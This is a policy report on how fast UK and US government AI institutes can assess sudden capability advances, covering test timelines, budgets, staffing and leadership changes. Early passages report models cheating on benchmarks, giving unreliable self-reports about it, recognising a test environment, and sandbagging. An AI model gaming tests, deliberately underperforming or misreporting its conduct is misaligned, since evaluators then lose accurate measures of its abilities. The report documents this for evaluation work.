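Models sometimes cheat on tests. In a CAISI research post from November 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts and found that some models had looked up the answer instead of working it out, and others had satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. Models succeeded by cheating in a few tenths of one per cent of the transcripts on two well-known public benchmarks, and in 4.8 per cent on one of CAISI's internal hacking benchmarks. The true rates could be higher, since the search could have missed some cases.

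All five models that UK AISI tested tried to cheat. The institute counted attempts whether or not they worked, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, and that a model's written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

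Some of the checking can be automated. The institute used another language model to flag suspicious behaviour and has published software for searching transcripts. But staff still review transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations. The institute says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results. It also admits that the extra checks slow it down and could, in the worst case, force it to discard results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had serious problems of this kind.

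### Comparing the results and briefing officials

A score means little until testers compare it with something, such as how long a human expert takes on the same task. These timings are best collected in advance, because timing an expert on a day-long task takes a day. UK AISI had only a few timings for its six longest narrow tasks, so its comparisons with people are weakest on long tasks, where the newest models are most impressive.

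Results from earlier models can also be ready beforehand, if the test conditions match. When UK AISI compared open-weight and closed models, it used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could include older results. It then checked the comparison using all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This was a sensible compromise because the low limit makes old and new results comparable and the high limit better shows what a model can do, but it requires running many tests twice.

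The last step is to tell officials what the results mean. A team can work out in advance who needs to know and which results would justify a warning, but it can't write the caveats until it has the results. According to IFP, briefings to American policymakers are infrequent because there are too few experts to give them, and the briefings tend to be general and cautious. If so, the results of a quick test might still reach officials slowly.

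### Adding up the delays

The response time, counted here from the day a model exists until officials have an assessment they can act on, is the sum of the eight delays:

*R* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₈.

This is the assessment time *a* used earlier, but measured from when the model exists instead of from when the public can use it. The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what might happen if a team doubled its staff, assuming that the model is closed and the team already has suitable tests.

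| Step | Days with current staff | Days with twice the staff | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the model exists | 4 | 4 | The developer |
| Agreeing access | 5 | 5 | The developer |
| Connecting it securely | 2 | 1 | Engineers |
| Choosing and adjusting tests | 2 | 1 | Test designers |
| Elicitation and full test runs | 6 | 6 | Length of runs and computing power |
| Checking transcripts | 6 | 3 | Reviewers |
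| Comparing results | 2 | 1 | Analysts |
| Briefing officials | 3 | 3 | Officials' availability |
| **Total** | **30** | **24** | |

Twice the staff saves six days out of 30. In general, if the team has *m* times its current staff,

*R* = 18 + 12/*m*.

Even an enormous team could not get below 18 days, because half of those days depend on the developer and the rest on test runs and when officials are available. The estimate overstates the benefit of extra staff, since it assumes that new people are as useful as existing ones from their first day. It also leaves out the overlap between steps. Reviewers can start on the first transcripts while later runs continue, which would shorten the total in both columns.

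Spending more on computing power would shorten the test runs only up to a point, because extra machines allow more attempts at once but don't make a single attempt finish much sooner. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. With a similar model, a team that needed a trial round and then a full round would wait more than three days, however many machines it had.

Having a test range already built saves the most time, though the table leaves that work out. If the team had to spend five months building one first, as with Zero Energy, the total would rise from 30 days to about 180. An agreement requiring the developer to give notice and access on the first day would save up to nine days, which is more than the team would save by doubling its staff. Extra people help most before the model arrives, when they can build tests, and after the runs, when someone has to read the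 transcripts.

### Why tests wear out

Tests built in advance help only if they still work when the model arrives. One problem is saturation, where models score too well on a test for the results to distinguish them. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at them, with a limit of 50 million tokens. UK AISI expected that simulated networks without defences would also stop distinguishing the best models, and said it would build harder ones with active monitoring and a response to attacks.

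A team can keep using a saturated test by making it artificially hard, as UK AISI did with its limit of 2.5 million tokens. This let UK AISI keep tracking progress on the old trend line, but officials who saw only that line would have had a poor idea of the danger.

Cheating also makes tests less useful over time, especially once the answers are public. Testers can close loopholes and write new tasks, but a more capable model may find loopholes that nobody had noticed. Secret tests should stay useful longer, although secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to check.

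Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in its isolated test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that a model can learn where it is, but not that it would behave differently as a result. A model that did might hide abilities or behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a low score would be less reassuring. The institute has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

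This is hard to reconcile with IFP's claim that CAISI's tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". IFP uses the claim to argue that CAISI could hire more engineers at the start and move them to other work later. In hacking, the evidence suggests that tests need updating sooner. Expert-level tasks went from impossible to mostly solved in a year, and a model solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it.

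The claim is more plausible for some other work. Software that runs tests and stores transcripts can last for years with routine maintenance. A test for political propaganda in Chinese models, which IFP also wants CAISI to run, may stay useful for longer because it does not depend on a task staying difficult. Even a saturated hacking test can still show when open-weight models catch up with older closed ones. But the tests most likely to detect a sudden advance are the ones near the limit of what models can do, and those become too easy first. A team that moved most of its test builders to other jobs after the first suite would probably have no useful test when the next jump came.

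## How much money, staff and computing power do they have, and how much would be enough?

A government that wants working tests ready when AI next advances suddenly has to pay for test builders, reviewers and computing power every year, even when nothing alarming happens. Britain spends several times as much on this as the United States, although most of the companies whose models need testing are American.

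### What the British institute has

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, or roughly $89 million at the exchange rate of about 1.34 used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, strategy and operations, and can award over £15 million in grants to outside researchers. These figures date from the tenure of its interim director, Adam Beaumont, who took over in September 2025.

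The institute's funding looks fairly secure. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for the institute in its 2025 Spending Review. The review set budgets for three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so this works out to £60 million to £80 million a year, which fits the institute's own figure.

On 23 October 2026, five days before the Budget, the government announced £120 million more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing, research and technical standards, but not how many years it covers. Spent in a single year, £120 million would nearly triple the institute's budget, to £186 million. Spread over three years, the period given for a smaller award to the AI Economics Institute, it would add £40 million a year, and over four years £30 million.

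The institute's share was less than a third of the Budget's new money for AI security. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade body techUK, puts the total at more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for automated cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control. This other spending could speed up the response to a warning, which probably takes longer than the assessment itself, but it won't help the institute assess a model any faster.

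For computing power, the institute has priority use of public machines that it values at more than £1.5 billion. The machines belong to national programmes that other researchers also use, so this figure isn't the institute's budget. The institute doesn't say how many hours it gets. Public supercomputers are most useful for open-weight models and for the institute's own research. They are of limited help with closed models, which normally run on the developer's own machines. The supply should grow, since the 2025 Spending Review also included money to expand one of the programmes, the AI Research Resource, twentyfold.

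### What the American centre has

CAISI's regular funding was $10 million in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million of it on CAISI, according to the instructions quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*.

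The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for technology projects. According to IFP, CAISI was to spend the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 on building evaluation tools and testing models. Half of the loan plus the regular $10 million gives the $15 million that IFP uses as the centre's 2026 budget.

NIST describes CAISI's duties but does not give its headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that refers to the British institute's technical staff, CAISI has about 30 people. IFP's cost model, explained below, gives a similar figure, because $15 million would pay for about 33 people and their expenses. Both figures are estimates, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated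 Press story from 8 November, reports that people have since left.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | £66 million a year, about $89 million (since September 2025 or earlier) | Up to $10 million a year (fiscal years 2024 to 2026) |
| Additional funding | £120 million, period not stated (announced October 2026) | $10 million loan (fiscal years 2025 and 2026 together) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams (since September 2025 or earlier) | About 30, estimated (mid-2026) |
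| Computing power | Priority use of public machines worth over £1.5 billion (since September 2025 or earlier) | Perhaps $1 million a year, estimated from IFP's cost model (2026) |

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer says the British institute has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, which matches the ratio of $89 million to $15 million (5.9). The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. At the October exchange rate, £66 million is nearly nine times $10 million, so the AP may have used a lower British figure. For example, £240 million spread over four years is £60 million a year, which is almost exactly eight times CAISI's $10 million.

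Both comparisons were reasonable when they appeared. CAISI still had money from the loan in July, but fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department has replaced that money, CAISI entered the autumn with a third less than it had in the summer.

The two governments differ less in what they can do than their budgets suggest. UK AISI also pays for research that CAISI isn't asked to do, such as work on how society can adapt to AI. CAISI can draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, and they don't appear in its budget. Even so, CAISI's team of 30 has to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, Chinese models and technical standards.

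### Pricing a better-equipped centre

Soon after the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, IFP published a detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration had given the centre, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and grouped them into four workstreams. It then estimated how many people each workstream would need and added the cost of supporting them. The estimate came to $26 million a year for a limited version of the centre and up to $84 million for one equipped to do all the tasks.

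IFP assumes that each person costs about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs. It then adds 10 per cent to the cost of staff for other overheads. Contracts and grants add another 10 per cent of that larger sum, and computing power adds 8 per cent of it. The total budget *B* is therefore

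*B* = *P* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 1.3*P*,

with *P* the cost of staff. The table applies these rules to the $84 million version. IFP gives the costs of the four workstreams, and the other amounts follow from its percentages, if the workstream costs cover staff alone.

| Part of the budget | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
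| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, operations and other support staff | 12.7 |
| Other overheads | 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | 7.1 |
| Computing power | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84.0** |

The $12.7 million for support staff looks high. It would pay for about one support worker for every four people in the workstreams, but IFP says it allowed one for every six to ten technical staff. Applying IFP's ratios to everyone in the workstreams would lower the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The difference is not a serious problem, because IFP describes its estimate as "up to" $84 million, but it shows that the figure is rough.

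The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including hacking and biological weapons. It could meet industry representatives twice a year and send a small team to international standards bodies. The full version would test more thoroughly and more often, and work closely with the intelligence agencies. It would also help set up a centre where banks, power companies and other essential services could report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another.

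Assessing a sudden advance doesn't require all of this. The two workstreams that build tests, track progress and run evaluations cost $38.3 million, nearly three-quarters of the $52 million for all four. If support costs shrank in proportion, a centre that did only this work would cost about $62 million a year. That is probably too low, because the centre would also have to brief officials, which IFP budgets for under another workstream.

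IFP may also have underestimated the cost of the tests, because its estimate relies on the doubtful assumption that finished tests last for years. If CAISI has to keep replacing the tests, the engineers who build them can't move to other work, and the centre will need other people to run the evaluations.

IFP checked its staffing estimates against UK AISI, so the closeness of its estimate to the British institute's budget is not independent confirmation. IFP also campaigns for more money for the centre. It was one of 26 organisations that signed a letter asking Congress for more funding for NIST and CAISI, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The British budget is still useful evidence by itself, because it shows roughly what a government has paid for a team that could build a range like Zero Energy and have it ready for a new model.

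### How far the computing money goes

IFP's full version of the centre would have about $5.7 million a year for computing power, and the limited version about $1.8 million. Epoch AI reports that one model's attempts at FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, cost more than $220,000 in computing power. The next table uses IFP's cost model to estimate what each budget would pay for and how many exercises of that size the computing money would cover.

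| Annual budget | People | Computing power | Exercises at $220,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (regular funding) | 22 | $0.7 million | 3 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.0 million | 4 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 44 | $1.4 million | 6 |
| $27 million (president's request for 2027) | 59 | $1.8 million | 8 |
| $84 million (IFP's full version) | 185 | $5.7 million | 25 |
| $100 million (draft Great American AI Act) | 220 | $6.8 million | 30 |

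If CAISI spent its computing money on nothing else, it could afford one such exercise about every two weeks with $84 million, or one every four months with $10 million. Open-weight models take about four months to catch up with closed ones at hacking.

Most evaluations should cost less than attempts at very hard mathematics, but a thorough hacking test can come close. UK AISI has 96 narrow hacking tasks and has allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts at every task would use at most

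96 × 10 × 50 million = 48 billion tokens.

At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $240,000 for one model. The actual cost would be lower, because a model that solves a task early stops using tokens. But the estimate covers only one kind of danger and leaves out the trial runs that elicitation requires.

A low token limit would save money but lead testers to underestimate what models can do, especially the newest ones. The need for computing power is therefore likely to rise faster than the need for staff, and a fixed 8 per cent may soon be too little. Developers could cover some of the shortfall by letting testers use their models free, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do for Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, but a government that relied on free access would depend even more on the companies it tests.

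### Matching Britain's share of spending

IFP also claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of total government spending to it as Britain does. That figure appears to be too high. British public spending is roughly £1.4 trillion a year, and US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion. The equivalent American budget is therefore

(£66 million ÷ £1.4 trillion) × $7 trillion ≈ $330 million.

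The British total includes local councils, so a fairer comparison might include American states and cities. That raises total US spending to about $11 trillion and the equivalent budget to about $520 million, still well short of IFP's $850 million. IFP's main text doesn't explain its calculation. Excluding pensions, benefits and debt interest from only the British total gives a result closer to IFP's, but then the two totals wouldn't be comparable.

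Even the lower figure is 33 times what Congress gives CAISI, so IFP is right that Britain makes a much greater effort relative to its size. But that comparison is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend. A cyber range costs a large government about the same to build as it costs a small one, and both countries have to run the same tests on a model. The two teams can also divide the work. Transformer notes that they have an agreement to share research and testing, and they assessed Kimi K3 together.

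### The proposals in Washington

American proposals to give CAISI more money are either appropriations or authorisations. An appropriations act provides money for a particular year. An authorisation act can establish an agency in law and set how much Congress may give it, but the agency still has to wait for an appropriation. H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act would authorise money, so Congress would have to vote again to fund the centre.

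The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $27 million for CAISI, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Even so, the $27 million would almost triple CAISI's regular funding and pay for slightly more than IFP's limited version.

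The same request would cut the rest of NIST severely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), it would reduce the agency's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. The account that pays for NIST's laboratories would fall by 42 per cent. IFP suggests NIST could move money from this account to CAISI, but NIST's managers would find that much harder while closing other programmes.

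Congress has been less severe with NIST, but its intentions for CAISI are less clear. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $1.1 billion. Neither summary mentions a sum for CAISI. The House committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The Senate committee's bill text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal year 2027.

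H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte of California, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this much money the centre could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

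Obernolte himself thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that amount as an amendment in committee and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Two people familiar with the discussions gave Transformer a different explanation, saying that a procedural rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which for CAISI was $20 million. Both accounts may be true. Better evidence about costs might settle Obernolte's doubt, but only the appropriators could raise the ceiling.

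The $100 million figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. They had not introduced it when Transformer described it in July. It had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because it would override some state AI laws, and more of them than most Democrats would accept. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it as separate bills instead.

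Senators have their own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, to put CAISI into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 26 February 2026. An earlier version got through committee in 2024 but went no further. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

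Legal status could be worth more to CAISI than the extra $10 million in H.R. 9363. In 2025 the commerce secretary changed the centre's name and priorities with an announcement, and a later secretary could close it just as easily. Tests, staff and agreements with developers take years to build, so the centre is a poor hedge if one official can cancel it. A law would make closing it slower and more public, though it would not guarantee a budget.

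### Is money the main constraint?

More money would increase the number and range of assessments more than it would speed up any single one. In the previous section's invented example, expanding the team from 33 people to 185 would cut the response time only from 30 days to about 20. But the larger team could test several models at once and would be more likely to have a suitable test when an advance came in an unexpected field.

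Some of CAISI's problems would cost nothing to fix. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. It also has no permanent leader. Its findings seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's models, although CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier. A budget of $84 million would improve its assessments, but officials could still ignore them.

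UK AISI has no power over developers either, yet Transformer judges it more influential within its own government. Its budget may be part of the reason, since a team that regularly finds things other agencies have missed is harder to ignore. But its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and that access doesn't depend on a large budget.

On balance, lack of money limits CAISI at its present size. Its $10 million pays for about 22 people, and losing two or three of them could leave it with nobody who understands a particular danger. The first $15 million or so of new money would therefore probably do the most good, and the $27 million request is a sensible minimum. Between $60 million and $90 million seems enough for a team that can test each major model thoroughly and keep building harder tests, provided that developers cooperate and officials listen. The case for spending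 more than that is weaker. Britain's institute already has funding in this range and is now more likely to be short of time with new models than short of money.

Money is also the easiest of these resources to find in an emergency. IFP lists several ways the administration could help CAISI without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. IFP also wants Congress to create a charitable foundation through which companies and donors could support NIST's work, though AI developers that contributed would help pay for the testing of their own products.

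Transfers like these could double CAISI's budget within months, but the centre would still have to find people to hire. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee in July that CAISI could use more resources because it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector.

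## Can governments hire and keep the specialists?

CAISI and UK AISI recruit from the same small group of people as the companies whose models they test. The companies pay far more and can also offer shares. Pay is only one of the obstacles, and some of the others would be cheaper to remove.

### The pay gap

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that staff below the institute's senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000. The American ceiling is almost the same. Most white-collar federal staff are paid on the General Schedule, and its highest grade, GS-15, topped out at $195,200 in 2025. IFP's cost model uses that salary.

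Company pay is harder to establish. The newspaper reports that many of the institute's staff gave up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. A package worth $2 million a year would be about ten times either government's pay ceiling. Companies probably offer that much to sought-after researchers, and an ordinary software engineer who moves into government may give up much less.

The newspaper doesn't separate salary from shares, which matters because a government can raise salaries but has no shares to give. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers a researcher $400,000 in salary and $1.6 million a year in shares. A government that doubled its pay ceiling to $390,000 would nearly match the salary, but the researcher would still give up $1.6 million a year in shares by joining. For an engineer with an offer of $350,000 and few shares, the same rise would close the gap.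 Higher government pay would therefore help most in recruiting people with offers like the engineer's, and very little with those who have offers like the researcher's.

Shares can also end up worth far more than anyone expected. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. After he joined the institute, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed likely to reach $900 billion, or 225 times as much. An early investor would have gained less than that, because new shares dilute the old ones as a company grows, but no public salary could match the gain. Hogarth told the newspaper that the choice was "expensive" but right.

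UK AISI pays well by the standards of British public research. Its lowest advertised level starts at £65,000. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post at £45,505 to £51,465 in its Offensive Security Unit, which also does AI security research for the government. The two jobs may require different experience, but UK AISI can probably outbid a university, even though it can't outbid OpenAI.

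### Ways around the normal pay scales

UK AISI pays up to £145,000 by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. One of its job adverts, *Expression of Interest*, sets out five levels. The last column of the table applies the advert's pension rate of 28.97 per cent to the base salary only.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension contribution |
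|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The allowance makes up nearly half of a level 7 researcher's £145,000 pay and doesn't count towards the pension, so the employer contributes £21,600 a year instead of about £42,000. The pension is still generous, but less so than the headline rate suggests.

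These jobs are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists, but the pay ceiling doesn't seem to change. An older advert for the institute, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, gives a level 7 base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, also totalling £145,000. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a researcher at that level got a slightly larger pension contribution but no rise in total pay.

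The institute also takes people on secondment, meaning that another employer lends them for a time. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reports that CAISI similarly brings in experts through guest researcher posts and work with non-profits, in addition to federal hiring. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in hacking, biology and the measurement of AI systems.

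Federal agencies can fill certain jobs through the excepted service, which exempts them from the usual competitive hiring rules. This can save time, but it doesn't by itself raise the pay ceiling. Senior scientific posts above GS-15 could pay up to about $226,000 in 2025, roughly $30,000 (16 per cent) more than the GS-15 maximum. But the government limits the number of these posts, and the extra pay is small compared with what a leading developer can offer.

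An agency can also borrow someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, usually for up to two years, extendable to four. The person can stay on their home employer's payroll, which helps with the pay ceiling. But the lender has to be a university, a state or local government, or another eligible non-profit body. Companies such as Anthropic and Google can't lend staff this way, so the route is least useful for recruiting people who recently built frontier models.

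### How long do people stay?

Good figures on retention are hard to find. The Associated Press story published by ABC News in November says the American centre "has experienced departures" but gives no number. UK AISI's headcount doesn't help much either, because a team that stays at 100 technical staff could still be replacing 40 of them each year.

The public can follow the careers of senior people. *Nate Burnikell*, an official biography, describes one long stay. Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce that became the institute, then led the institute's research and evaluation teams, and is now its chief strategy officer. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left the institute in 2025 but stayed in government. He first took a more senior post in the institute's parent department, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. In August 2026 he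 was appointed to run the AI Taskforce from the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

These cases are a poor guide to how long test builders stay, because governments don't usually announce an engineer's departure for an AI company. That engineer may have been the only person who understood how a particular cyber range worked. Most of the question could be answered with four annual figures: how many technical staff left, how long they had served, how many of them went to AI developers, and how many posts were empty. Either government could publish these without revealing anything about a model.

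### The cost of turnover

Without real figures, a simple calculation can still show how much turnover matters. Suppose that people stay for an average of *s* months and that, after someone leaves, the post stays empty for *r* months. The average share of posts standing empty is

*v* = *r* / (*s* + *r*).

If specialists stay 24 months and replacing each one takes 6, a post is empty for 6 of every 30 months, so on average a fifth of posts are empty. Both durations are invented, and the table shows the share of empty posts for other durations.

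| Average stay | Replacement takes 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 24 months | 11% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 36 months | 8% | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| 48 months | 6% | 11% | 16% | 20% |

The vacancy rate depends only on the ratio between how long specialists stay and how long it takes to replace them. If they stay 24 months and replacing them takes 6, a government could bring the rate down to 11 per cent either by persuading them to stay twice as long or by replacing them twice as fast. Faster hiring is probably cheaper, because the government controls its own hiring process but not what OpenAI pays.

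Longer stays have another advantage, though, since new people need time to learn the job. If that takes 3 months, the share of posts with a fully trained person in them is

(*s* − 3) / (*s* + *r*).

This gives 70 per cent in the original example. Halving the replacement time raises it to 78 per cent, while doubling the stay raises it to 83 per cent.

Empty posts would slow a single assessment only slightly. In the earlier example of a 30-day assessment, losing a fifth of the staff would add about three days. A more serious problem is that the empty post may be the only one covering the relevant field. If a team has one biologist and that post is empty a fifth of the time, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody will be there to assess a sudden advance in biology. With two biologists whose departures are unrelated, and each post empty a fifth of the time, the chance that both are empty is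 4 per cent. The real risk is higher because departures often come together, for instance when a company hires several colleagues at once or a new minister cuts a programme.

The calculation also assumes that recruiting starts only after someone leaves. If a tester has a fixed two-year term, the team can start looking for a successor after 18 months and may have no gap. A planned departure is therefore much less damaging than a surprise one, even after the same length of service.

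### Clearance, shares and moving house

Security checks are one reason replacing people can take a long time. Everyone who joins UK AISI needs a basic personnel check, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. Some posts require much more. The strategic awareness job reposted by IT Jobs Watch requires a clearance that normally requires at least two years' residence in Britain, and a willingness to go through the stricter Developed Vetting. A researcher who moved from San Francisco would normally have to live in Britain for at least two years, the length of a typical tour, before being eligible to start.

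Nationality rules are strictest for the most sensitive work. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, an advert for a job on the institute's chemical and biological team, says the required clearance is "largely restricted to UK nationals". Other teams can recruit more widely. The institute encourages people of any nationality to apply, and an American, Xander Davies, leads the group that tries to break through models' safeguards.

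A government could reduce the delay by vetting promising candidates before it has a vacancy for them. Some checks would be wasted on people who never take a job, but that waste would be small compared with the harm of leaving an important post empty for half a year. The government could also call on the vetted candidates in an emergency.

Specialists can avoid moving more easily than they used to. CAISI has offices in San Francisco and Washington, so a researcher in California may not have to leave. UK AISI's main office is in London, but it lets some people work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh and Bristol. Selling shares is harder to avoid. A tester who owns part of a developer stands to gain if its models do well, and the only complete remedy is to give up the shares, which may be most of the tester's wealth.

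### Three heads in four months

In 2026 the American centre gave potential recruits another reason to hesitate. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director in April. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days, although he had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. They acted after realising he had worked there, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which cites the Washington Post.

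Chris Fall, whose professional background was very different from Burns's, replaced him the same month. Fall had a doctorate in neuroscience, had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the resignation was confirmed on Monday 20 July. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

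Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting head while remaining director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November, when ABC News published the Associated Press story.

Testing continued, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out three days after officials confirmed Fall's departure. Tests already under way can continue for a while without a director. Hiring, negotiating with developers and deciding which tests to build next are more likely to suffer, because Raman has to do them while running the whole of NIST.

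The effect on recruitment may last longer. Burns had made the sacrifices that governments ask of people from industry, and he lost the job within a week. Anyone considering a similar move has to allow for the risk of giving up shares and moving house for nothing. A salary increase of $30,000 would not cover that risk. It might help more to pay experts for a period if the government removes them without cause, and to establish the centre in law.

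Lower-level staff may also be nervous. The former officials who described the centre's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. This is only indirect evidence about morale, but the events of the spring probably had some effect on whether people wanted to stay.

### A gentler change in London

Britain also changed most of the institute's leadership in 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was interim director for about a year. In August Henry de Zoete became director, and Burnikell took up his present post. De Zoete had advised the government on AI and played a key part in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had founded a technology company, Look After My Bills.

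Losing Jade Leung probably mattered more to the technical work. She had led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer, and had also advised the prime minister on AI since August 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

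The announcement promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" but did not mention a new chief technology officer. De Zoete and Burnikell were still in charge at the end of November, when they wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

Leung's departure ended that double role. The institute still has allies near the top of government, because Ilott's taskforce is in the prime minister's office. About six weeks after Leung stepped back, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range. This is only weak evidence that it can manage without her, because staff had done much of the preparation while she was there. A better test will be whether it has a harder range ready for the next jump.

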